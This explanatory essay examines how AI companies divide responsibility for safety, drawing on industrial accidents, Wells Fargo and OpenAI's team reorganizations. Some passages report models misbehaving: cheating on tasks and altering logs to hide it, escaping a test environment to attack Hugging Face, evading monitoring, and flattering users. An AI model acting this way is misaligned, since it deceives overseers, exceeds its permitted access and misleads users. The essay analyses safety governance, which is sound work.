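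Outside reports have two limits that a company can't easily remove. Most outsiders see a model only after its release, and they never see the versions that a company uses internally. Reports may also describe flaws that developers can't patch. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI systems often contain such flaws, which changes the priorities for disclosing and limiting them. If a customer reports an edited log, the company needs someone inside who has the authority to restrict what the coding model can write to, or to warn other customers, while it works out how to train the behavior away.

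## Does spreading responsibility across an organization work better?

The engineer found the edited log file because she was working with the logs anyway. She wasn't on a red team or a safety team. If people like her notice problems first, the company might do better to make every team responsible for the safety of what it builds.

That would settle who is responsible for the log. Her team trained the model, knows how it writes to files and can change the training, so she wouldn't have to persuade a stranger in another department before anyone tried a fix. A specialist who learned about the edit from a memo might need days to understand what she already knows.

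### The argument against a separate team

Dean Ball argued for spreading responsibility for safety within AI companies in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, published in May 2024. OpenAI had just broken up its Superalignment team, formed the previous summer to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders had left, and one of them, Jan Leike, had publicly criticized the company, saying it should put much more of its effort into safety and security. Ball suspected that breaking up the team was a healthy move.

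Ball argued that a separate safety team acts as an internal regulator, which easily divides a company into "us" and "them". Engineers collaborate with the team less, and managers may start to discount its warnings, even the correct ones. The team also has so much to check that it will probably develop a blind spot. Ball quotes Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher in Brisbane, who criticizes safety departments preoccupied with counting violations and incidents. Dekker thinks they turn safety from an ethical responsibility of the people doing the work into "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". If safety at a gas plant means satisfying an auditor, a technician has little reason to mention a danger the auditor didn't ask about.

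Ball also notes that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team, because making models smarter is the purpose of the whole company. He wants safety to have the same standing. But capabilities don't need a team to defend them, because launches, sales and promotions already depend on them. An engineer who delays a launch over a log file can't count on a similar reward, so a company that spreads responsibility for safety would have to provide one.

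Ball's historical evidence is weaker. Working engineers raised the problems that destroyed Challenger and Columbia, while the safety staff were absent in one case and went along with managers in the other. Ball, however, writes that safety teams at NASA raised the problems and managers ignored them. The accidents support the claim that people close to the work see danger first, but they don't show that an assertive safety team had taught everyone else to stop listening.

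Some Hyperdimensional readers objected in the comments. One argued that Superalignment was a research project rather than a watchdog, comparing it to the Anthropic researchers who study how models work internally. This reader thought OpenAI's separate trust and safety team was closer to what Ball had in mind, and agreed that when the aim is a safe product, companies should normally build safety into core engineering. Ball replied that the Superalignment team had seemed to think the entire organization was accountable to it. Another reader pointed out that a company can have a research team and make safety everyone's job. A third wrote that disasters after ignored warnings are evidence against ignoring a safety team, but don't show that a company is safer without one.

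The readers have the better argument about Superalignment. A team that develops methods no product team has time for isn't taking over anyone's duty to check logs, although colleagues might still become less careful if they mistakenly believed it was watching for problems. Ball's position is also milder than it first appears, because he calls some centralized oversight essential and says he isn't against having safety staff. The remaining dispute is about how much power specialists should have when a unit's manager disagrees with them.

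### BP before its two disasters

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Hydrocarbons escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. In 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has written a book about each accident and argues that BP's decentralized structure contributed to both.

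BP treated each site almost as a freestanding company. The refinery had a process safety manager, whose job was to prevent fires, explosions and leaks rather than falls and cut hands. But Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, explains that this person reported to a health and safety manager with little interest in process safety, and had no direct line to the head of the refinery or to the safety vice president at headquarters. The vice president's staff wrote standards but had no role in making sure the sites met them.

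According to Hopkins, BP's engineers also answered to line managers before the Gulf of Mexico blowout. When an engineer at a site suggested a safer practice, the manager immediately weighed it against cost and production. No senior engineer outside the site assessed the idea, so the manager alone could reject it.

Hopkins also argues in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* that most people learn what is dangerous from experience, but major accidents are so rare that almost nobody has been in one. A drilling crew that relies on one barrier in a well, when it should have two or three, usually has no accident and concludes that one is enough. At a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, 97% of the people who work there for 30 years will never see one. This is a serious problem for the claim that those closest to the work notice danger first, because experience mainly teaches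 them to notice what happens often.

At Texas City, however, people at the refinery did notice the danger, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) 2007 final report on the explosion. Weeks before the accident, consultants told the refinery's managers that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". The site's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". In February, refinery managers had presented the consultants' main findings to two of BP's refining vice presidents.

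The refinery was much worse at reporting individual incidents. The vent system that released the hydrocarbons had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three of them never reached any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. According to the same safety plan, people weren't reporting everything, "in fear of consequences". So the general warning reached high levels of the company, but many of the details that might have made it convincing stayed at the refinery.

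Cost made up 50% of the bonus formula at BP's Texas City refinery and safety 10%, with safety measured only by the injury rate. A BP vice president said that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery, but didn't because that rate had improved.

The accident is nonetheless a poor test of decentralization, because the refinery was also badly underfunded. Capital spending there fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000. For most of that time the refinery belonged to Amoco, which had a centralized safety system, so central specialists were apparently not enough to keep the refinery in good repair. BP decentralized safety and disbanded Amoco's central process safety group only after the two companies merged.

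Headquarters also ordered the later cuts, telling BP's refineries in 1999 to reduce costs by 25%. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, while Texas City came close to meeting the target. Here, a local manager's independence protected safety from headquarters. Brady quotes Hopkins's advice to look at what an organization centralizes to learn what matters to it. BP centralized its financial targets and left each site to manage explosion risk.

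Hopkins has since gone further, claiming that an organization's structure largely determines its culture (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). Texas City fits this claim only if "structure" includes who sets the budget and what the bonuses reward.

Ball and Hopkins draw nearly opposite lessons from the Gulf of Mexico blowout. Ball cites it as a case of safety staff who had become too absorbed in compliance and policing. Hopkins writes that BP's safety experts had very little power and answered to commercial managers. Both could be right, since specialists who can't stop a job may well end up doing paperwork. But Ball would move more specialists into the units, while Hopkins would have them report to a boss outside the units.

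### Three incidents at one oil company

Monteiro and colleagues studied an oil company where safety managers reported to the site boss, and their study shows individual decisions in more detail. In the first of three incidents, two production facilities each had a spare pump out of service. The pumps supplied fluid to a system that protected the plant.

Facility A had two pumps, either of which could do the whole job. When it lost one, its staff decided that this was a "change" under company rules, analyzed the risk and paid for a temporary outside supply. Facility B had three pumps and needed two. When it lost one, its staff reasoned that two were still running, so nothing had changed, and they operated for almost two months without extra protection. The regulator inspected both facilities, noticed the difference and shut B down until it repaired the pump or assessed the risk.

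Monteiro and colleagues don't calculate which facility was in more danger. For a rough comparison, suppose each pump has a 5% chance of failing when needed and the pumps fail independently.

| | Chance the system fails, all pumps in service | Chance the system fails, spare pump out |
|---|---|---|
| Facility A (needs one of two pumps) | 0.25% | 5% |
| Facility B (needs two of three pumps) | 0.7% | 9.8% |

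On these assumptions, the facility whose staff saw no change had made its system about 13 times as likely to fail, and was in roughly twice as much danger as the one that bought a backup. Its staff asked whether the situation met the definition of a change, when they should have asked whether the risk had gone up. A team of AI testers could make the same mistake by asking whether an edited log fits a tracked category.

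The second incident was a fire. A company standard required crews doing a certain job on oil wells to separate out the gas and burn it in a flare if the well produced a lot of gas. Engineers then revised the standard to require this at every well. One production site didn't have enough flares under its contract, so its staff assessed the risk of releasing the separated gas into the air unburned and judged it acceptable if someone checked the air with portable gas detectors. The well produced so much gas that this plan violated even the old version of the standard.

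The site's managers approved three such waivers within two months. Nobody had consulted the engineers who wrote the standard. On the day of the fire, nobody used the detectors. Two hours after work began, a cloud of gas ignited and severely injured two operators.

Sending waiver requests to head office helps to the extent that the person deciding there knows more than the sites do or has less to gain from saying yes. Suppose ten sites each consider one dangerous waiver a year and wrongly approve it 5% of the time. The chance of at least one bad approval in a year is about 40%. If a central engineer decides all ten requests and is just as likely to be wrong about each, the chance is still about 40%. If the engineer is wrong only 1% of the time, it falls to just under 10%.

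A mistake made centrally also spreads to the sites. The third incident was the hot bolting that two senior leaders stopped on an expert's advice. A technical department serving the whole production business had written the flawed procedure, and the sites followed it without question. Monteiro and colleagues attribute the error to the lack of an independent safety check on that department, which seems fair. But a site that had insisted on writing its own procedure might have avoided the problem.

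### Wells Fargo's own risk staff

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, let its business lines employ their own risk managers. Senior executives told the head of each line to "run it like you own it". At the Community Bank, its retail business, sales goals put so much pressure on staff that some opened accounts customers hadn't authorized.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. It describes many signs of trouble. The share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% by 2012, which suggests that more people were getting accounts they didn't want. Regional leaders told their superiors that the sales goals were unrealistic and led to sales of products customers didn't need.

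The news mostly went no higher than the top of the Community Bank. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, disliked hearing it, and its risk officer worked for her. The company's chief risk officer depended on that officer for information and could do little more than "cajole and persuade" Tolstedt. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the Community Bank had dismissed for sales violations and received a presentation that mentioned 230. The board learned the real figure, about 5,300 over five years, from settlements with the authorities in September 2016.

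This is stronger evidence against distribution than Texas City, because the person whose business was causing the harm also controlled what others heard about it. But a central department with a narrow remit can miss problems just as easily as a local one, and those outside the Community Bank did, despite having a good deal of information. Human resources had records of complaints and dismissals but no way of putting them together. Lawyers dealt with one case at a time. Auditors tested the bank's controls, found most of them effective, and didn't think it was their job to ask why so many employees were cheating. Well into 2015, these departments believed that customers had suffered no harm, because they counted only fees and penalties as harm.

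Wells Fargo's directors concluded that a strong central risk function works best, and the bank moved 4,100 risk employees into its central function in 2016. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo* notes that the rest of the industry had already abandoned the fragmented model the bank had been using. But banks with a central risk officer have also had disasters, including JPMorgan's $6 billion trading loss.

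All these cases have a selection problem. Inquiries follow failures, so they leave out decentralized companies where nothing went wrong. Monteiro and colleagues chose their oil company because its safety function was highly decentralized, and they had no centralized company to compare it with. In each case, the local specialists also depended on a boss with production or sales targets. A company could instead put safety staff in every unit, fund them centrally and have someone other than the local boss judge their work. We can't tell from these failures how that would turn out.

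### When several people could act

Distribution has another weakness that doesn't depend on bosses or budgets: diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves a danger to the others.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others are also aware of it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). A student sat alone in a room and talked to other students over an intercom. One of them, a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four. The groups were small, with only 13 students each in the first and last.

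The victim's prospects hardly change, though, if every listener is as likely to help as the student in the experiment and they decide independently:

| People who could help | Chance that each one does | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each person became less reliable, and the extra people almost exactly made up for it. An organization that spread a duty over five people with the same result would be paying five people for about as much vigilance as one person provides alone.

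Another experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968 had a worse result. Students were filling in questionnaires when smoke began to enter the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had behaved independently, at least one should have reported it in 98% of groups, but someone did in only three groups out of eight. Unlike the students with the intercom, these students could see the other two calmly carrying on, and they seem to have taken that as a sign that the smoke was harmless.

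Evidence from real emergencies can be more encouraging. Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries, and at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. But a fight is easier to recognize as a problem than an edited log file. If ten engineers see the file in a shared channel and nobody comments, each has some reason to think it is normal. They might do better to look at the logs separately and write down what they think before seeing anyone else's opinion.

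### Why more guards can mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about nuclear plants in 2004, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that this could backfire in three ways:

- "Common-mode error": the extra protection introduces a way for the whole system to fail.
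- "Social shirking": each guard does less because others are on duty.
- "Overcompensation": people feel safer and take more risks.

Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* gives two of Sagan's examples of the first. Extra engines protect an aircraft against losing all of them, but each one could also explode and bring it down. Extra bodyguards make it more likely that one of them is an infiltrator. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an infiltrator, the chance of having at least one is 0.5% with five guards and 4.9% with fifty. Whether this added risk outweighs the protection depends on how much damage one guard can do alone.

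For the same reason, it matters which powers a company spreads around. When many people can look for problems, one alert person may be enough to find one. But if each of them can also switch off a safeguard or accept a risk, a problem may result from one person's carelessness.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error and shirking could each make the system less secure, but overcompensation alone did not. The simulation shows that these mechanisms could reduce security, but not how often they do. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggests that larger forces may also weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and cites interviews with guards as some evidence that this happened at American plants after 2001. He also notes that Sagan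 himself concedes these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Adding guards could still make a plant much safer.

### Duties without authority

Technology companies have tried giving people in or near product teams a duty to raise ethical problems. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners who did this work. The practitioners described a lack of accountability, incentives that conflicted with the work, and organizations that mostly acted in response to outside pressure.

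In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues found that employees who promoted AI ethics struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their work was hard to measure with the metrics used to set goals, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem therefore became personally risky, especially for people from marginalized groups.

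Both studies describe the industry before the leading AI companies adopted their current safety frameworks, and frustrated people may be more willing to give interviews. But in 2025, Ren and colleagues described similar trouble among red teamers in China, including the team whose leaders ordered it to stop its attacks. Working close to the product doesn't help much when the person who spots a problem has to ask the product's owner to address it as a favor.

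Many software companies use "security champions", developers who look after security in their own team alongside their normal work. A champion could be very good at noticing the edited log. But champions usually have little authority, and their managers still have launch dates to meet. Good comparisons of how many security flaws teams ship with and without a champion are hard to find.

Elected or union-appointed safety representatives have a longer record. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, found that British manufacturing workplaces had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees where unions chose all the worker members of a joint safety committee than where managers handled safety without consulting workers. Workplaces with strong unions differ in other ways, so the committees may not account for the whole gap, and injury rates are a poor guide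 to the risk of an explosion. The study is still some of the best evidence that spreading responsibility can work.

Unlike champions, these representatives don't owe their position to the manager they may have to challenge. Swedish law also allows a safety representative to halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger. If ten people in a company had that power over a model's release, any one of them could delay it over a concern, even a mistaken one. In Sweden the halt lasts only until the national regulator rules on it, so the representative doesn't have the final say on whether the work is safe.

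## How do AI companies divide responsibility for safety?

What happens to the engineer's note about the edited log file depends partly on which company employs her. Most leading AI companies have published frameworks for handling severe risks, which usually identify the person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. They give much less detail about who could overrule that person, or who sets the goals and pay of the people giving safety advice.

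### Who decides at seven companies

OpenAI's row in this table describes 2026, while the other rows come from policies and commitments dated 2024 or 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed by December 2026.

| Company | Who assesses or advises | Who decides on a release | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A head of safety, leads for separate subjects, and a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can reverse the decision | Whether the Preparedness staff still work as one team |
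| Anthropic (May 2025) | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy | The chief executive and that officer | Who prevails if the two disagree |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Safety researchers and several governance councils | The councils, which approve plans for dangerous models | Which council has the last word |
| Meta (February 2025) | Company researchers and outside experts | Senior decision-makers | Which executives these are |
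| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess models for its AI governance program | The executives in charge of that program, or their delegates | Who could overrule them |
| xAI (August 2025) | A planned "risk owner" for each major type of risk | Not specified | Who the owners are and whom they report to |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese company (May 2024) | Not specified, though it promised to assign safety roles | Not specified | Almost everything |

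Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a safety officer decided together whether to go ahead with a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their reasons with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. But the safety officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he had a stake in the research too.

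xAI's plan for risk owners falls between the centralized and distributed models. It would be easier to know whom to blame than at a company that simply told everyone to be careful, because one person would have to answer for each risk. The engineer would still have to work out which owner, if any, was responsible for a model that edits its own logs.

Zhipu signed the safety commitments that governments and companies agreed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including a promise to assign roles and resources for managing severe risks. It was not among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed in December 2025, so an outsider can't tell whether it has a strong safety team, a weak one or none. The company may well do more than it has published.

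### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but the April 2025 version shows how it has divided the four powers. The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. Before a release that the framework covers, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. It can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose changes.

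The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. OpenAI states that its leadership can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The group aims to recommend actions that are as "non-disruptive as possible". The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Members can therefore see that anyone who kept objecting to launches could lose their place within a year, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

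Letting the chief executive decide on releases, rather than the review group, has two advantages. One slow member of the group can't block a release by delaying its review, and everyone knows who must answer for the decision, which is often unclear when several bodies share it. The drawback is that the chief executive must also answer for revenue and launch dates, so any independent check has to come from the board.

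OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was at first a weak check on the company's leadership. When the board set it up in May 2024, one of its four original members was Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and The Decoder reported that it could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the board can reverse a leadership decision.

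OpenAI has since restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, overseen by a nonprofit. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), only the nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors. The nonprofit can also remove them, and it oversees safety decisions through the Safety and Security Committee. In those decisions, the corporation may consider only its mission, not interests such as shareholders' profits.

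These are strong formal powers to decide and to stop work, but a board committee can use them only if it knows about a problem. Wells Fargo's board committee asked the right question in 2015 and got a badly incomplete answer. OpenAI's committee reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model in 2024, and OpenAI promised the committee regular reports and regular contact with the safety and security teams. The contact may be more useful than the reports, because a committee member who talks to the testers might hear about an edited log that the reports don't cover.

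In August 2026 OpenAI also described how staff much further down the organization can stop work. When its monitoring system detects that a model in training or testing has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. For a release, by contrast, the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains. The same monitoring system checks for attempts to defeat safeguards, so it might flag the edited log. But the 30-minute rule would apply only if the edit looked like a breach of a critical boundary.

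OpenAI has shown that it can stop expensive work. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company didn't identify who ordered either halt in its account, which therefore doesn't show whether anyone below the chief executive could have ordered them.

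### Three teams that OpenAI closed

The framework describes how decisions should work, but OpenAI has repeatedly changed who does the safety work. The Superalignment team, which was broken up in May 2024, was the first of three specialist teams to close in less than two years. Ball thought its breakup might be healthy. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

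The second was AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. The group's economic research went to the company's new chief economist, and Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go.

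The third team was Mission Alignment, whose purpose OpenAI had described as ensuring that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values. In February 2026, the company confirmed that it had moved the team's members to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

The three teams that were closed had different jobs. Superalignment did long-term research, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment had a remit so broad that it is hard to say which risks it was responsible for. Under the framework, none of them decided on releases. At an AI company with three such teams, the engineer might not have been able to get any of them to examine her log file.

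People with time to think about problems that have no launch date may notice dangers nobody has listed, and moving them to product work takes up that time. OpenAI could reply that they take their knowledge with them, which is Ball's argument for spreading safety through the company. But that works only if their new jobs leave them time to think about those problems, and nothing OpenAI has published shows whether they did.

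Many of these people didn't move to other teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August. He thought they were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. This is one former employee's count, and he had left because he was unhappy with the company. If the count is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these specialists in eight months.

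### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese, according to WIRED. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

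Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving after two years in the job. Heidecke's work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework requires. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, says OpenAI had now put safety under a research executive for the second time in less than two years.

Chen told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them in shorter cycles. That is a reason to move safety staff closer to research. Many of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed began too late for anyone to fix a basic flaw cheaply. A safety researcher who attends the planning meetings for a training run can object before the company has spent money on the run.

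The same speed is also a reason for independence. A shorter release cycle leaves less time to investigate something odd, and asking for another week will annoy more people. When the safety staff and the training staff disagree, Glaese can settle the matter before it reaches the chief executive. She might settle it in favor of safety. Having led alignment work, she knows far more about AI safety than the oil company's site managers knew about process safety. But the structure also has to work under the next vice president, who might come from the training side.

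The Safety Advisory Group can bypass this line because it sends its recommendations to the company's leadership. Its strength depends on its members. According to Obsolete, OpenAI put all of its safety governance under the group in 2025, when Sandhini Agarwal chaired it. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, though she may have handed over the chair earlier because the position rotates.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam and Heidecke left at about the same time, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Balu found that safety experts often rely on personal credibility and on knowing whom to call. If that is true at OpenAI, four senior departures within weeks could weaken its safety function even if the company filled every position the next day.

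### The Preparedness dispute

At OpenAI, the Preparedness team was the one most directly concerned with catastrophic risks. The company announced the team in October 2023, two months before its first framework, to measure dangerous capabilities in its models. The team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on one of the company's healthcare projects. The position still existed in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to the framework.

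In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks from its models at the end of July. This was a few weeks after OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper reported that responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity had passed to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

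OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, which had not asked for comment before running its story. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to CTech, OpenAI believes the change integrates safety more deeply into model development.

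Both accounts include separate leads for separate subjects. They differ on whether those leads and their staff still form a team.

If the Financial Times is right, each risk has an owner who works among other specialists in the subject. The biology lead may learn about a new laboratory technique sooner than a general safety team would. But comparing the subjects is nobody's daily job. Jain could do it, but she would depend on what each lead chose to tell her, much as the chief risk officer at Wells Fargo depended on the risk officers in the business lines.

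If OpenAI is right, the company still has a central team, and the three leads are its senior members. Jain would then set their goals and judge their work, so a lead could bring her bad news about a model without defying a product boss. That would make it safer to report problems upward, but everyone on the team would still be under the research organization.

OpenAI's framework describes a risk that crosses subjects. A model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which OpenAI warns could damage its ability to track and limit all the other risks. Suppose the biology lead relies on that monitoring to catch people who ask the model for help with a pathogen. If the cyber lead finds that the model can evade it, the biology lead's assessment changes, even though the model's biological capabilities have not. Two leads on the same team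 might discuss this over lunch, but if they are on separate teams, someone has to know that the finding matters to both.

Some risks may also have no lead. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The three subjects that the spokesperson listed cover cyberattacks, most of the weapons risks and part of loss of control, but not manipulation, for which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The spokesperson may have been giving examples rather than a full list.

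The edited log file would be a good test of either arrangement because it doesn't fall under biology, and it is doubtful that it falls under cybersecurity or self-improvement. Under both accounts, Jain would probably have to decide who was responsible for it, while the company was releasing models faster than before.

OpenAI has issued a denial but hasn't explained whether the leads' staff share a budget, or whether anyone writes a single assessment covering all the subjects. Those answers would be more useful than knowing whether OpenAI keeps the name "Preparedness".

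### How the frameworks score

The best comparison across companies is the December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, who scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

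| Area | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, while some of the science of measuring AI risk doesn't exist yet. For example, a company can appoint an internal auditor next month, but it may have to invent a test to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

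Few companies had committed to having people who could challenge management. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 25% each because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was unclear at most companies who made the final decision or held a veto.

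The scores cover only written commitments, so they would not reflect an excellent internal critic whom a company had never mentioned in public. They also depend on a standard that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier that year, so a company that manages risk well in an unusual way would get little credit for it.

In the bank studies, banks that had to appoint risk officers by law did not become measurably safer, which is another reason not to read too much into a zero. A low score on this criterion shows that an AI company hasn't promised what a bank has to provide, but not that the promise would reduce the company's risk. The evidence from Ellul and Yerramilli does suggest that a powerful risk function might reduce it.

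OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* after the scoring. It lists a chief compliance officer, a general counsel and a chief information security officer among those who may propose changes to the framework. It gives none of them a veto over releases, and it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions. Little seems to have changed, then, about who can challenge the chief executive.

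### What the EU, California and the White House ask for

Companies that sell the most capable models in the European Union can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. That chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

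- Oversight, which belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership, which belongs to the executives who run research and products, and to the managers under them.
- Support and monitoring, which belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- Assurance, which belongs to internal or outside auditors.

A company that assigns the four parts this way is presumed to have met the requirement. It may choose another arrangement, but then it has to show that the arrangement is good enough.

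The code therefore makes the people who build a model, rather than a central safety team, responsible for its risks. A specialist outside their line of command monitors how they manage those risks. Under this scheme, the engineer's manager would have to answer for the edited log, and the safety executive would have to notice if the manager did nothing.

OpenAI's reorganization of July 2026 fits the second part well and the third part badly. An executive who runs both research and safety can own the risks of research, but could not be the independent monitor that the code describes. OpenAI may have given that job to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. In its public framework, OpenAI divides responsibility mainly by legal entity. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees severe risks for EU purposes, is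 responsible for complying with the European code. The public document is a summary, so the full version could be more specific about who monitors whom.

In California, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including those from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, but it may still affect how lawyers write these frameworks, because making commitments more binding gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. If a company promises that its head of safety can stop a release, and the chief executive then overrules that person, a regulator can check that the promise was broken, whereas a promise to "consider"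 pausing is almost impossible to break.

The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have until December 31 to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The signatories include SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but not Microsoft. The internal teams are meant to check the controls, which is similar to the monitoring role in the European code.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The four organizations are closer to a red team than to the accord's auditors.

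A company could meet the year-end deadline by renaming an existing safety team. If that team designed the controls, it would be checking its own work. If it reports to the head of research, it would also be checking the work of the person who decides its pay. But under the accord, the team's findings go to a board committee, so at least one group above the head of research should hear about them.

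## When AI companies missed a risk, did the division of responsibility matter?

OpenAI described a real case much like the engineer's edited log file in an August 2026 technical report. While investigating how its models came to attack Hugging Face that July, the company found that models that had cheated on their tasks sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide the cheating.

Readers can use accounts like this one to ask who was responsible for a risk, who first saw signs of it, and where the warning stopped being passed on. But the companies write these accounts themselves and rarely explain the reasoning behind bad decisions.

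### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

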